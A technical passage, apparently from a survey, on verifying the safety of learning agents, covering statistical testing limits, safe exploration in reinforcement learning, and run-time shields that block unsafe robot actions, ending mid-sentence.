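The last row is the requirement usually quoted for civil airliners. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years, so a thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than three centuries. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined whether other evidence could support such a figure for software, including models of how reliability improves as engineers fix faults, and arguments from good engineering practice. They concluded that combining different kinds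 of evidence helps, but not enough to support a figure this demanding. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, while acknowledging that very high reliability is extremely hard to demonstrate this way.

The middle row comes from *Driving to Safety* (2016), in which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The 1.09 deaths is the rate for American drivers at the time. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo's larger fleet has now driven about that far. Its injury record is informative because injuries are much more common than deaths, with about 180 injury crashes over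 that distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want a much lower death rate, one in 10⁹ hours of driving. Demonstrating that rate at 30 miles per hour would take 90 billion miles without a death, over 300 times Waymo's total.

A clean record is also weaker evidence about the future than it may seem. If the engineers considered every collision rate equally plausible before the test, then by Bayes' theorem, after n clean trips the probability that the next n will also be clean is about one half. A robot that has completed 30,000 clean trips would have about even odds of completing another 30,000 without a collision. Engineers with good reasons to expect a low rate can be more confident, but part of their confidence comes from those reasons and not from the test.

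### Independence and change

All these figures assume that the trials are independent and that the test resembles later use. For learned agents, both assumptions are weak.

Suppose the robot's distance sensor misreads polished floors, so the robot collides on one trip in 100 in warehouses with them and never collides elsewhere. A record of 30,000 clean trips in one warehouse shows that this warehouse has no polished floor, but it gives almost no information about the next one. For a claim about warehouses in general, the 30,000 trips count as only one independent trial. If the engineers instead run 1,000 trips in each of 30 randomly chosen warehouses, a clean record shows that at most about 10% of warehouses have polished floors. The collision rate across all warehouses could still be 0.001, ten times the limit the engineers would get by treating the 30,000 trips as independent.

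The choice of when to stop testing can also undermine the result. If a company restarts the count after every collision and stops at 30,000 clean trips in a row, even a robot that falls short of the safety target will eventually pass. Kueffner and colleagues found a subtler version of this mistake in most existing methods for estimating probabilities in unknown MDPs. These methods keep sampling until their confidence interval is narrow enough, but treat each new interval as if it were the only one. This invalidates their published proofs, although the methods that use Hoeffding's inequality are so cautious that the researchers found no case where they reliably failed. A confidence sequence fixes the problem by providing a series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, so engineers can stop at any time. In Kueffner and colleagues' experiments, confidence sequences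 and other improvements cut the number of samples to about a fiftieth of what the best earlier methods needed.

No such remedy exists for a change in the environment, as with the robot that passed its test by day and then worked at night. If even 1% of future trips take place in untested conditions, for example among a new type of forklift, the robot might collide on every one of those trips. The upper limit on its overall collision rate is then just over 0.01, about a hundred times the 0.0001 that the test seemed to show. To lower that limit, the engineers have to test the robot among the new forklifts or have some other reason to believe that it can cope with them.

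Retraining changes the robot itself. If a fleet makes 5,000 trips a week and its engineers update the policy every Monday, no version completes more than 5,000 trips. Even a perfect record supports an upper limit no lower than 0.0006 on the chance of failure per trip for the version in use, unless the engineers can show that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged.

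## Safety while the agent is still learning

If engineers retrain an agent every week, a guarantee about its final policy may never take effect. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) also require safety throughout training. When training runs in episodes, the expected cost of the policy π_n must stay within the limit in every episode n, including the first.

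Training can be unsafe even when violations become rare and the final policy is safe. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports that, for several earlier algorithms, the best known bound on the total excess cost over K episodes grows like √K. With a hundred times as many episodes, this bound allows ten times as much total excess cost, even though the average it allows per episode is ten times smaller.

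### The first trial

An agent that knows nothing cannot be sure of avoiding every catastrophe during training. At the start, it cannot tell catastrophic actions from harmless ones. It can find out what an action does only by taking it, and a catastrophe cannot be undone. The agent therefore has to take unfamiliar actions, and risk a catastrophe, to learn anything.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two environments. In one, action a earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action b leads to a state where the agent earns 0 forever. In the other, the two actions swap roles. An agent that starts with action a with probability p enters the bad state on its first step with probability 1 − p in one environment and p in the other, so in at least one of them the probability is one half or more. Kosoy calls such a state a trap. More data would have revealed the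 rare transitions of the previous section, but here the agent's first action can trap it. Once it is trapped, its regret, which is the reward it loses compared with the best policy, grows in proportion to time.

Vignola and colleagues conclude that safety without prior knowledge is "generally ill-posed", because nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about the unknown environment.

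Even a learner that starts with known safe actions may be unable to reach the best safe action. In *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, Sridharan and Yoo (2024) study a learner that must satisfy an unknown constraint on every round and gets a noisy measurement of the constraint only at the action it takes. They give the learner an initial set of safe actions because learning would otherwise be impossible. Suppose every action in this set is worse than the best safe action by at least c, and even perfect knowledge of the constraint on the set would not prove any other action safe. If the learner takes only provably safe actions, it can never leave the set, so its regret after T rounds is at least cT.

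In the simplest example, an action is a vector a, the constraint is f·a ≤ 0 for an unknown vector f, and the only action known to be safe is a = 0. Since f·0 is zero whatever f is, the learner gains no information about f by repeating this action. A robot allowed only to stand still has much the same problem. The problem disappears if the learner's total constraint violation only has to grow more slowly than the number of rounds, because the learner may then try any action that its data have not ruled out.

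Methods for safe exploration have to weaken one of the three premises by assuming that the agent starts with some knowledge, that it can learn from something other than trial, or that mistakes in its environment are recoverable.

### A safe policy with room to spare

Liu and colleagues assume that the agent already has a policy whose expected cost c⁰ is strictly below the limit τ. The slack, τ − c⁰, limits how much the agent can explore. Suppose the warehouse robot is allowed 0.001 collisions per trip and knows that the long route causes 0.0001 per trip. It knows nothing about the short route, which might cause a collision every time. If it takes the short route on one trip in 1,112, chosen at random, its expected collision rate stays within the limit even in that worst case. With half the slack, it could take the short route only about half as often.

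Their algorithm repeats the safe policy until it has enough data for a cautious estimate of that policy's cost. From then on it considers only policies whose cost is within the limit on a pessimistic estimate, and picks the one with the highest reward on an optimistic estimate. With probability at least 1 − δ, no episode's policy exceeds the limit. Over K episodes of H steps, with |S| states and |A| actions, the main term of the regret bound is, up to logarithms,

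H³ √(|S|³ |A| K) / (τ − c⁰).

"Zero violation" here means that the expected cost stays within τ in every episode, so the robot can still hit someone on its experimental trips. The theorem also assumes that each episode starts afresh, so a trap can do no harm beyond the end of an episode. This is reasonable for a simulator, but not for a physical robot, which may wreck itself on one trip and be unable to start the next.

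If the agent knows that a strictly safe policy exists and knows its constraint cost, but not which policy it is, Liu and colleagues can no longer guarantee zero violation. They prove instead that the total violation stays below a bound that does not depend on the number of episodes, K. Episodes below the limit can offset episodes above it in this total.

### Smoothness and the certified region

An agent can also learn about untried actions from similar ones it has tried, but only if the cost varies in some regular way. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023) explain in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that without any regularity, the agent cannot infer whether its decisions are safe.

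Suppose the robot is learning how fast it can round a corner. It swings wider at higher speeds, and its safety margin is the clearance in metres between its side and a shelf. At 1 metre per second it measures a margin of 0.2. If the engineers know that the margin changes by at most 2 for each unit of speed, the margin at speed v is at least

0.2 − 2 |v − 1|.

This is at least zero for every speed within 0.1 of the tested one, so one test certifies all speeds from 0.9 to 1.1. The number 2 is a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a function can change.

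The robot can now test 1.1, a speed already certified as safe. Suppose the true margin falls by 1 per unit of speed and reaches zero at 1.2. The test gives a margin of 0.1, which certifies speeds up to 1.15. A test at 1.15 gives 0.05 and certifies speeds up to 1.175. Each test halves the distance between the certified region and the true limit, so after ten tests the gap is 0.0002, and the robot has never exceeded the limit.

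The region stops growing earlier when measurements are imperfect. If readings can be wrong by 0.02, the engineers must subtract 0.02 from each, and growth ends where the reading falls to 0.02. In this example that happens between 1.16 and 1.2.

The certified region also cannot cross a gap. If the robot is learning where it can drive, and a strip of wet floor separates two dry areas, the certified region ends at the strip. The robot will never go to the far side, even if it is safe and contains the best route. This is an example of Sridharan and Yoo's safe set that cannot grow.

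Choosing too large a Lipschitz constant slows the robot's progress. With 20 in place of 2, each test covers only a twentieth of the remaining distance, and the robot needs 14 tests to get halfway to the limit instead of one. Choosing too small a constant is dangerous because an unsafe speed can be certified as safe. If the margin can really change by 5 per unit, the speed of 1.1 that the first test "certified" could have a margin of −0.3. Tests can show that a constant is too small, when two readings differ by more than it allows, but they cannot confirm that it is large enough, because the margin may change slowly at every tested speed and then drop steeply. The robot may therefore discover that the constant is too small only when it collides with something.

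Vignola and colleagues make a similar assumption about how the environment behaves. The engineers start with an approximate model, such as a simulator, and a bound B on how far the real environment can differ from it. They also need a policy that stays below the cost limit, with some slack, in every environment within that bound. The algorithm draws many possible environments at random and accepts only policies that are safe in all of them. With enough draws, at least one is probably close to the real environment, so a policy that is safe in every sample, with a small allowance for error, is also safe in the real one.

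The number of draws required can be very large. For 95% confidence and a state described by four numbers, Vignola and colleagues' formula gives about 8,900 draws if B is 2 and about 200 million if B is 3, even without a term that can only increase the result. Far fewer were enough in their experiments, but an engineer who uses fewer is relying on those experiments rather than on the theorem. Their guarantee also limits expected cost over episodes of fixed length, so it treats traps much as Liu and colleagues' guarantee does.

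### Getting home again

A robot can satisfy its safety limit at every moment and still drive down a ramp it cannot climb. Learning theorists often exclude this case by assuming the environment is ergodic, meaning some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, object that most physical systems would break before they had explored much. They therefore allow the environment to contain traps and require the agent to preserve its ability to return.

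"Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes" defines an exploration policy as δ-safe if, when the agent is recalled at a random time, a return policy would bring it back to its starting state with probability at least δ. For example, a helicopter learning to fly could still land safely when the experiment ends. The agent must use the same return policy in every environment it considers possible. Suppose a robot enters a side aisle with one exit, which is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a wrong turn is fatal. There is certainly a way back, but if the robot cannot tell which side the exit is on, it will return only half the time.

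Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely. Moldovan and Abbeel use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Every policy that meets this condition is δ-safe, though the condition may exclude some safe policies. The probability δ depends on the agent's beliefs about its environment, so the guarantee can fail if those beliefs are wrong. For example, it does not protect the agent from a trap to which the agent assigns zero probability.

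Being able to return also doesn't prevent harm, since the robot could knock somebody over on the way. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines returnability with smoothness and tests this on a simulated Mars rover. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty, uses the slopes the rover has already crossed to predict which others are safe. The rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach, and kept out of a crater. Without the returnability condition, it soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. It also explored unsafely when returnability was the only condition, treating every state as reachable.

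Wachi, Hashimoto and their co-authors instead rule out traps by assuming that the agent has an emergency stop, which returns it to the start from any state. The agent uses the stop whenever it cannot certify any action as safe. The assumption is reasonable for a robot that a person can carry back to its dock, but not for a rover on Mars.

### What fewer violations cost

If the agent knows no safe action, some violations are unavoidable. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, measure total violation by adding up the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit at each step, without letting safe steps offset unsafe ones. They prove that any algorithm whose expected regret over T steps is at most T/24 in every MDP must have an expected total violation of order √(ST) or more in some MDP with S states. An algorithm can therefore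 guarantee a smaller total violation only by giving up a fixed share of the possible reward in some MDP.

A second theorem shows that limiting violations can increase regret. For some sets of MDPs, an unconstrained learner can keep its regret to order T^(1/4), but any learner that keeps its total violation to order √T must have regret of order √T in at least one MDP in the set. Over 100 million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the regret is 100 for the unconstrained learner and 10,000 for the one that limits violations.

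Xiong and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches the violation bound up to logarithmic factors. It starts by treating every action as safe and removes those it finds lead to danger. If every unsafe state exceeds the limit by at least some fixed amount, the algorithm's total violation stays almost constant however long it runs. The MDPs used to prove the √(ST) bound must therefore contain states only slightly over the limit, which take many visits to distinguish from safe ones.

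This is less reassuring when the dangers are severe, because the agent may still have to visit each one to discover it. The theorem assumes that the agent can survive these visits and that every episode starts from a safe state. It also assumes that some policy avoids unsafe states with certainty, so again it doesn't apply to the warehouse robot.

### Agents that try everything

All these results apply only to restricted kinds of environment. A more theoretical line of work studies what an agent can guarantee when its environment could be any that a computer can simulate, including ones that change over time or contain traps. A common goal in this work is asymptotic optimality, which means that the agent eventually does as well as possible from the situation it is in by then.

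Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that asymptotic optimality is a dangerous goal. If an agent stops trying some course of action, its experience is compatible with an environment in which one more try would bring the maximum reward forever. To be asymptotically optimal in that environment too, the agent must keep trying every course of action. If one of them always carries at least a fixed risk of destroying the agent, repeated tries will eventually destroy it.

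With probability 1, the agent either destroys itself or becomes what Cohen and colleagues call incapacitated, meaning that it no longer has any real opportunity to destroy itself. The theorem assumes that the true environment does not offer nearly maximal reward forever. This result is compatible with optimality because the definition of optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its present situation, and in a trap every policy does equally badly.

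Asymptotic safety has the same weakness, since it permits any finite number of early disasters. The forum post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe* argues that a stronger guarantee may be hard to get even for an agent that learns correctly what people want. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince such an agent that everyone was better off dead, and cosmic rays could, with a tiny probability, flip the bits in its memory needed to produce that sequence. The probability that the agent stays safe for its whole life is therefore less than 1.

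The argument rules out only that extreme standard, not a guarantee of lifetime safety with probability 0.999999. The post itself treats the risk from cosmic rays as acceptable. One commenter proposes a PAC bound, but expects such bounds to be available for MDPs and probably not for general environments.

### Asking a mentor

If somebody else already knows that an action is dangerous, an agent can learn this without taking the action. In Kosoy's example with actions a and b, the agent can tell which environment it is in by watching a trustworthy advisor act once.

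In Kosoy's algorithm, the agent picks a hypothesis about the environment according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for that hypothesis, but delegates the choice of action to an advisor unless it is confident that the advisor might take the same action. The advisor must never enter a trap, and must take an optimal action with at least some minimum probability in every state. Under these assumptions, the average regret per step tends to zero as the agent plans further ahead. A planning horizon 10,000 times longer requires only about ten times as many delegations.

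The theorem covers a finite list of N hypotheses, and its regret bound contains a factor of N^(3/2). With 100 hypotheses and all other constants equal to 1, the bound is informative only for horizons longer than about 10¹² steps. The algorithm also discards unlikely hypotheses, and it may enter a trap if it discards the true one. The theorem therefore shows that entering a trap is unlikely rather than impossible.

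People disagree about whether such assumptions could hold outside a finite MDP. In the comments on *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, one participant suggests assuming that the advisor always stays close enough to the best course to be able to return to it. Another answers that this is usually impossible in the real world. The first replies that most superficially reasonable actions have no important irreversible consequences. That seems true of most trips through a warehouse, but safety depends on the actions that do have such consequences.

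*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows much more general environments. The agent keeps the most probable world models, just enough of them for their combined probability to reach a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value across those models. It asks a mentor when the mentor seems likely to do much better, or when every policy has a worst-case value of zero.

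This agent can avoid a disaster that nobody has described to it. Take any event E that has never happened, and imagine a world model that matches the true environment until E occurs and gives zero reward ever after. No observation so far can count against this model, so it keeps a fixed share of the true model's probability. If β is close enough to 1, the agent includes it in its worst case and avoids causing E. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

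1 − (1 − β) / (c w),

where w is the initial probability of the true environment and c is the imagined model's initial probability divided by w. If w is one in a million and c one in a thousand, a guarantee of 99% requires 1 − β to be at most 10⁻¹¹. Letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start can raise w considerably.

Traps may exist here, but the designers must trust the mentor not to enter them, because the theorem does not cover events the mentor causes. The true environment must be among the agent's models, and E must be simple enough for those models to detect. In the limit, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and almost never asks for help, but there is no bound on how long this takes and no practical algorithm for complex environments. The agent is also as reluctant to cause a good new event as a disastrous one.

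In both papers, Cohen and his co-authors prefer a mentor who acts to one who watches and intervenes. A human pilot may never perform some complicated fatal manoeuvre because it would not occur to them, but they may also fail to recognise the danger when a machine begins it.

### Abstaining without a mentor

There may be too few human mentors for the number of systems in use. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. In each round, the agent sees an input and either abstains, for a reward of 0, or commits to a policy it already has. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is known to work on a familiar input, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from that input.

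The agent always abstains on inputs beyond a distance of ln T, where T is the number of rounds. Within that distance, it divides the inputs into small cells and commits in each cell until it has evidence that committing there is harmful. With a million rounds and L = 2, the distance is about 14 and a single mistake loses at most about 28. Later rounds can make up for that loss, so no mistake is catastrophic on this scale. When the inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the agent's average regret per round tends to zero. The result is mainly useful for inputs with few features, because the regret falls very slowly when there are many.

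Caution cannot help if every input is far from the familiar ones. Liaw and Plaut prove that when all inputs lie at distance T, no algorithm can guarantee that its average regret tends to zero, because a single trial might lose as much as all later rounds could gain. They also acknowledge that their model has no true traps, since a long enough run can make up for any loss. The agent also needs to know L, which, like the Lipschitz constant for the robot's corner, it cannot safely learn by trial.

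## Shields: blocking unsafe actions at run time

A shield is a separate component between the agent and its environment. It checks each action the agent proposes and replaces any that could lead to a safety violation. Unlike the methods of the previous section, which build caution into the learning algorithm, a shield leaves the algorithm unchanged. Engineers must supply a model of the environment beforehand, but the guarantee then holds from the first training step, whatever policy the agent follows.

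### Building a shield

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) explains the construction with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to save energy. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second. Whether it is open or closed, 0 to 1 litre flows out each second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. The agent must also keep each new valve setting for at least three seconds, to limit wear.

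Engineers first write the safety property as an automaton, a state machine that reads the trajectory step by step and enters an error state once it has read a bad prefix. The tank's automaton has six other states, which record whether the valve is open and whether it may change yet. They then write an abstraction, a coarse model that must allow everything the real environment can do but may allow more. The tank's abstraction has 100 states, one for each litre of water level, and the flow limits determine the possible transitions between them. It leaves out probabilities and energy.

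The next step combines the two into a game with 602 states, one for each pair of automaton state and water level, plus two special states. At each turn the environment picks a water level and the agent picks a valve setting. One special state is the error state, and the agent loses if the game reaches it. The game enters the other, which Alshiekh and colleagues call "paradise", if the tank does something the abstraction rules out. The agent then wins automatically, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the abstraction.

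A computer then works backwards from the error state, as Könighofer and colleagues describe. It marks a state as dangerous if, whatever the agent does, the environment can respond in a way that leads to the error state or to a state already marked. It repeats this until it finds no new dangerous states, which takes time proportional to the size of the game. The unmarked states form the winning region, from which the agent can always avoid a violation. The shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in that region.

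For the tank, this means the valve must not open when the level is above 93 litres, because once open it has to stay open for three seconds, during which as much as 6 litres could flow in and none flow out. Opening it at 95 litres breaks no rule immediately, but it could make an overflow unavoidable.

A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions to choose from, or it can check the agent's chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. If the shield replaces actions, the policy may remain unsafe on its own, so the shield must stay in place after training.

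Alshiekh and colleagues prove two guarantees, the first of which is safety. The system starts in the winning region, every state in that region has at least one action that keeps the system there, and the shield allows only such actions, so by induction the system never leaves. This holds however the agent chooses among the allowed actions, so the policy can be a large neural network that nobody understands, or one that changes after every step.

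The second guarantee is minimal interference, which means that the shield blocks an action only if allowing it would be unsafe in some environment that fits both the abstraction and everything observed so far. In that environment, taking the action leads to a violation with positive probability, whatever the agent does later.

The shield's interference is minimal only relative to the abstraction. If at least half a litre always flows out of the real tank each second, opening the valve at 94 litres is harmless, but the shield still blocks it because the abstraction allows an outflow of zero.

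Shields can also speed up learning. In one simulation by Könighofer and colleagues, a drone had to deliver packages, and its shield used a model in which a second drone was actively trying to hit it. The shielded agent never collided during training and learned the task in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent needed.

### Allowing some risk

No such shield exists for the warehouse robot, because both of its routes can end in a collision. A shield could instead allow an action if the total risk would stay below a limit when the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards.

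Könighofer and colleagues give an example in which the total risk can exceed the limit despite the shield. An agent takes four steps, and at each one it chooses between action A, which has no risk, and action B, which has a 10% chance of disaster. The limit on the total risk is also 10%. At every step, taking B once and then only A would meet the limit, so the shield allows B every time. An agent that always takes B meets disaster with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. They accept this weakness because the stricter alternatives tend to be hard to compute or to block too much.

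Another common design, the δ-shield, compares each action with the safest one available. It allows an action if δ times the lowest risk achievable after it is at most the lowest risk achievable from the current state. With δ = 0.5, an action may at most double the lowest achievable risk. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, point out that this rule does not limit total risk.

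In a longer version of their example, a robot faces an unavoidable 10% risk at the end of its route and passes 50 crossings on the way. At each crossing it can take a shortcut with a 10% chance of a crash. A shortcut raises the lowest achievable risk from 10% to 19%, which is less than double, so the shield allows it every time. A robot that takes all 50 shortcuts crashes with probability 99.5%. If the unavoidable risk were zero, the same shield would block every shortcut, because twice zero is still zero.

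If a shield allows some risk, bad luck can take the agent into a state where every action exceeds the risk limit. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual practice of allowing only the least risky action in such a state. Some systems instead use a fixed response, such as braking or landing.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

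A shield that remembers the agent's earlier choices can do better than a δ-shield. Ideally it would keep the total risk within the limit and never interfere with a policy that already does so. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments where no shield can do both.

The counterexample has only five states. In warehouse terms, a fair coin sends the robot into aisle 1 or aisle 2. In either aisle it can drive slowly, which is safe, or fast, which always causes a collision. The collision probability may be at most 0.5. A policy that drives fast only in aisle 1 has a collision probability of 0.5, so a fully permissive shield must let the robot drive fast there. By the same reasoning, it must let the robot drive fast in aisle 2. But then it also allows a policy that drives fast in both aisles, which has a collision probability of 1.

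The shield cannot distinguish these policies because it observes only the current run. If a robot speeds up in aisle 1, that run doesn't show what the robot would have done in aisle 2, but the total risk depends on both. This problem disappears when the limit is zero, because a policy then meets the limit only if it has no risk in either aisle, so the shield can check each aisle separately.

The same example works for other limits if the engineers add a step at the start. For a limit of 0.1, the robot crashes immediately with probability 0.05, reaches the coin toss with probability 0.1, and otherwise finishes safely. If its risk from the coin toss onward is r, its total risk is 0.05 + 0.1r. This is at most 0.1 exactly when r is at most 0.5, as before.

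### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

Heck and colleagues then ask what a shield can achieve if it gives up part of one guarantee. Their optimistic shield treats the agent as if it would act as safely as possible wherever the shield has not seen it act. It adds up the extra risk that the agent has taken so far:

Σ Pr(h_k) (Q_min(s_k, d_k) − V_min(s_k)).

Here Pr(h_k) is the probability of reaching step k by the observed path, V_min is the lowest collision probability achievable from state s_k, and Q_min is the lowest achievable after the agent's choice d_k. The shield allows a choice if this sum is at most the limit minus V_min at the start. Driving fast in aisle 1 adds 0.5 × (1 − 0) = 0.5, which equals the limit, so the shield allows it. The same calculation applies in aisle 2. The optimistic shield never blocks a safe policy, but here it also allows the policy that always collides.

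The pessimistic shield assumes the agent will act as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It allows risky choices only after the agent has been cautious enough to offset that assumed danger. In the example, it allows only slow driving. It guarantees safety but is too strict to be useful in most situations.

A saturated shield is safe and cannot allow any more policies without becoming unsafe. In the example, one saturated shield allows fast driving only in aisle 1 and another only in aisle 2. A third allows it with a probability of up to 0.3 in aisle 1 and up to 0.7 in aisle 2. Heck and colleagues prove that a saturated shield always exists. There are usually many, and each permits some safe policies that the others block, so the engineers must decide which safe policies matter most.

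Heck and colleagues base this decision on the agent's own behaviour. They start with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then go through a log of choices the agent proposed. They allow each choice if the most dangerous policy the shield would then permit still meets the limit. The order matters because allowing an unimportant choice early can leave too little room under the limit for a more useful one later.

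An online version of this works without a log. It blocks a new choice the first time the agent proposes it, and may allow it from the next run onwards. The shield must not change during a run. Otherwise, it could allow fast driving in aisle 1 or aisle 2, whichever the coin sent the robot to, and the robot would always collide.

Heck and colleagues tested their shields on four simulated tasks, with three agents and three risk limits for each. The table shows some of their results, listing for each shield the risk and then the share of the agent's proposed actions that the shield allowed. The "greedy" agent maximises reward and ignores safety. The δ-shield in the table limits the increase in risk to a fixed amount, so it can allow some risk even when a zero-risk action exists.

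| Task, agent and risk limit | Classical | δ-shield | Online | From a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy, 0.2 | 0; 2% | 0.125; 74% | 0.125; 94% | 0.125; 97% |
| Power management, greedy, 0.01 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.010; 79% | 0.010; 79% |
| Drone delivery, greedy, 0.2 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.160; 54% | 0.200; 66% |
| Drone delivery, random, 0.2 | 0; 72% | 0.052; 84% | 0; 72% | 0; 72% |

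The δ-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. In the power-management task, it blocked no actions and the risk was 48 times the limit. The new shields stayed within the limit everywhere and often allowed far more than the classical shield, but they did not always help. With an agent that acts at random, few choices recur often enough for the shield to learn to allow them, which may explain the last row. The pessimistic shield was about as strict as the classical one, and the optimistic shield had no advantage over the δ-shield.

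Computing time was not an obstacle. Even the slowest of the new shields handled about 700 decisions per second, and the largest model had 87,000 states. But Heck and colleagues assume that engineers know every transition probability in the model exactly.

### Shields for probabilities learned from data

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace each transition probability with an interval estimated from samples. Suppose a robot has taken an action 1,000 times without a collision. The most likely estimate of the collision probability is zero, but their 95% confidence interval extends to about 0.0037. If the model has 100 transitions and the engineers want 95% confidence in all the intervals together, the interval for this collision must extend to about 0.0083. They then design the shield for the worst combination of probabilities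 within the intervals. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield meets the risk limit in the real MDP.

They also prove that their shield, when computed exactly, allows every policy that is safe for all probabilities within the intervals. This does not contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, because the agent here must give the shield more information. Along with its chosen action, it requests a risk allowance for each possible next state. The shield accepts the request only if the average of these allowances, weighted by the worst-case probabilities, is no more than the current allowance.

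In the example with two aisles, a robot that is going to drive fast only in aisle 1 declares allowances of 1 and 0 before the coin toss. Their average is 0.5, so the shield accepts. To drive fast in both aisles, the robot would have to declare 1 and 1, and the shield would refuse. The declaration gives the shield information about the other aisle, which an ordinary shield lacks.

In tests on media streaming, a grid world and Pacman, shields built from the most likely estimates of the probabilities often missed the safety target when samples were few. The robust shields met it, and with more samples their rewards approached those of a shield built from the true probabilities. The safety rates were measured over only 15 test episodes per configuration, repeated with three random seeds, so the theorem is stronger evidence of safety than the tests.

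Too few samples can leave the intervals so wide that no shield exists. The engineers also need to know which transitions are possible, or a lower limit on their probability, as with the PAC guarantees for unlimited horizons. And they have to sample every action in every state, including the dangerous ones. A simulator makes this easy, but then the guarantee depends on the simulator's accuracy. With a physical robot, collecting the data could cause the accidents the shield is supposed to prevent.

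### Recovering with a backup policy

A recovery-based shield allows an action if a backup policy, designed or trained only for safety, could take over immediately afterwards and avoid a violation with high enough probability. Otherwise, the backup policy acts instead.

Goodall and Belardinelli limit the total risk by giving each step t its own allowance ε_t, with the allowances adding up to at most ε. If the backup policy is free of risk at the start, the total risk is then at most ε, because every later danger comes from an action the shield allowed. In the four-step example with a limit of 0.1, equal allowances would be 0.025 per step, so the shield would never allow B. This prevents the total risk of 0.34, but it also blocks a policy that would take B only once and stay within the limit.

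The guarantee holds from the start if the engineers know the transition probabilities. If the agent estimates them, the guarantee holds with high confidence after enough visits to every state-action pair. A problem with 100 states, a danger horizon of 10 steps and a permitted error of 0.001 needs 10¹⁰ visits to each pair, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If the agent learns without a model, the theorem guarantees safety only after learning has converged.

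Although this kind of shield is strict, an agent can earn more reward with it than with one that requires declarations. Goodall and Belardinelli compared their shield with an earlier one, which requires the agent to divide its risk among the next states as well as choose an action. The agent with their shield earned more reward in all four tasks, and they attribute this to the other agent having a larger set of choices to learn. With each shield, the agent missed the safety target in one task by at most a percentage point, which may be sampling error.

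*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) extends the idea to machines with continuous positions and speeds. The agent learns a model of how the machine moves, including how uncertain the model is. The shield allows an action only if the backup controller could very probably return the machine to a known safe region within a fixed number of steps. The guarantee treats the machine's dynamics as unknown, but it assumes that engineers already have such a controller and region. That assumption is plausible for a machine that engineers can stabilise near a resting position without knowing how it behaves elsewhere.

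### Checking the model at run time

A shield can also fail because the environment stops behaving as the model predicts. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the game then moves to the paradise state, where it counts as won and the shield allows every action from then on. This happens if, for example, a faulty valve lets 3 litres into the tank in one second. The safety theorem is still true, because it covers only tanks that fit the abstraction, but it no longer guarantees this tank's safety.

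In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer start from a computer-checked proof about a model of the machine's physics and derive two tests from it. One checks whether the proof covers a proposed action. The other checks whether the last observed change fits the model, as Strauss and Mitsch's monitor does for cars.

Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for half a second. According to the model, it should then be travelling at 11 metres per second and have moved 5.25 metres. If the sensors measure a speed of 10.6, perhaps because the wheels are slipping on ice, the second test fails.

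As long as this test succeeds, the agent may choose only actions covered by the proof, and Fulton and Platzer prove that it stays safe. After the test fails, the agent may choose any action, because the proof no longer gives a reason to trust the actions it covers. For example, braking may be the wrong response on ice even if it is right on a dry road.

To guide the agent in this situation, Fulton and Platzer turn the test into a measure of how far the observations are from the model's predictions, and reward the agent for reducing it. This reduced the number of unsafe states in what they call preliminary experiments, but it gives no guarantee of safety. The warning may also come too late, as with Strauss and Mitsch's monitor.

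### Recognising the state

All these shields need the current state of the environment as input. In a simulator, the shield can read the exact position of every object, but a real robot has to estimate those positions from cameras and other sensors.

Hunt, Fulton and colleagues (2020), in *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning*, train an object detector to find the things that matter for safety. They need only one picture of each object and one background, from which they generate training images. The shield uses the detected positions, while the agent learns from the whole image. They assume that every detected position is within a distance ε of the true one, and build this margin into the rule for approaching an obstacle:

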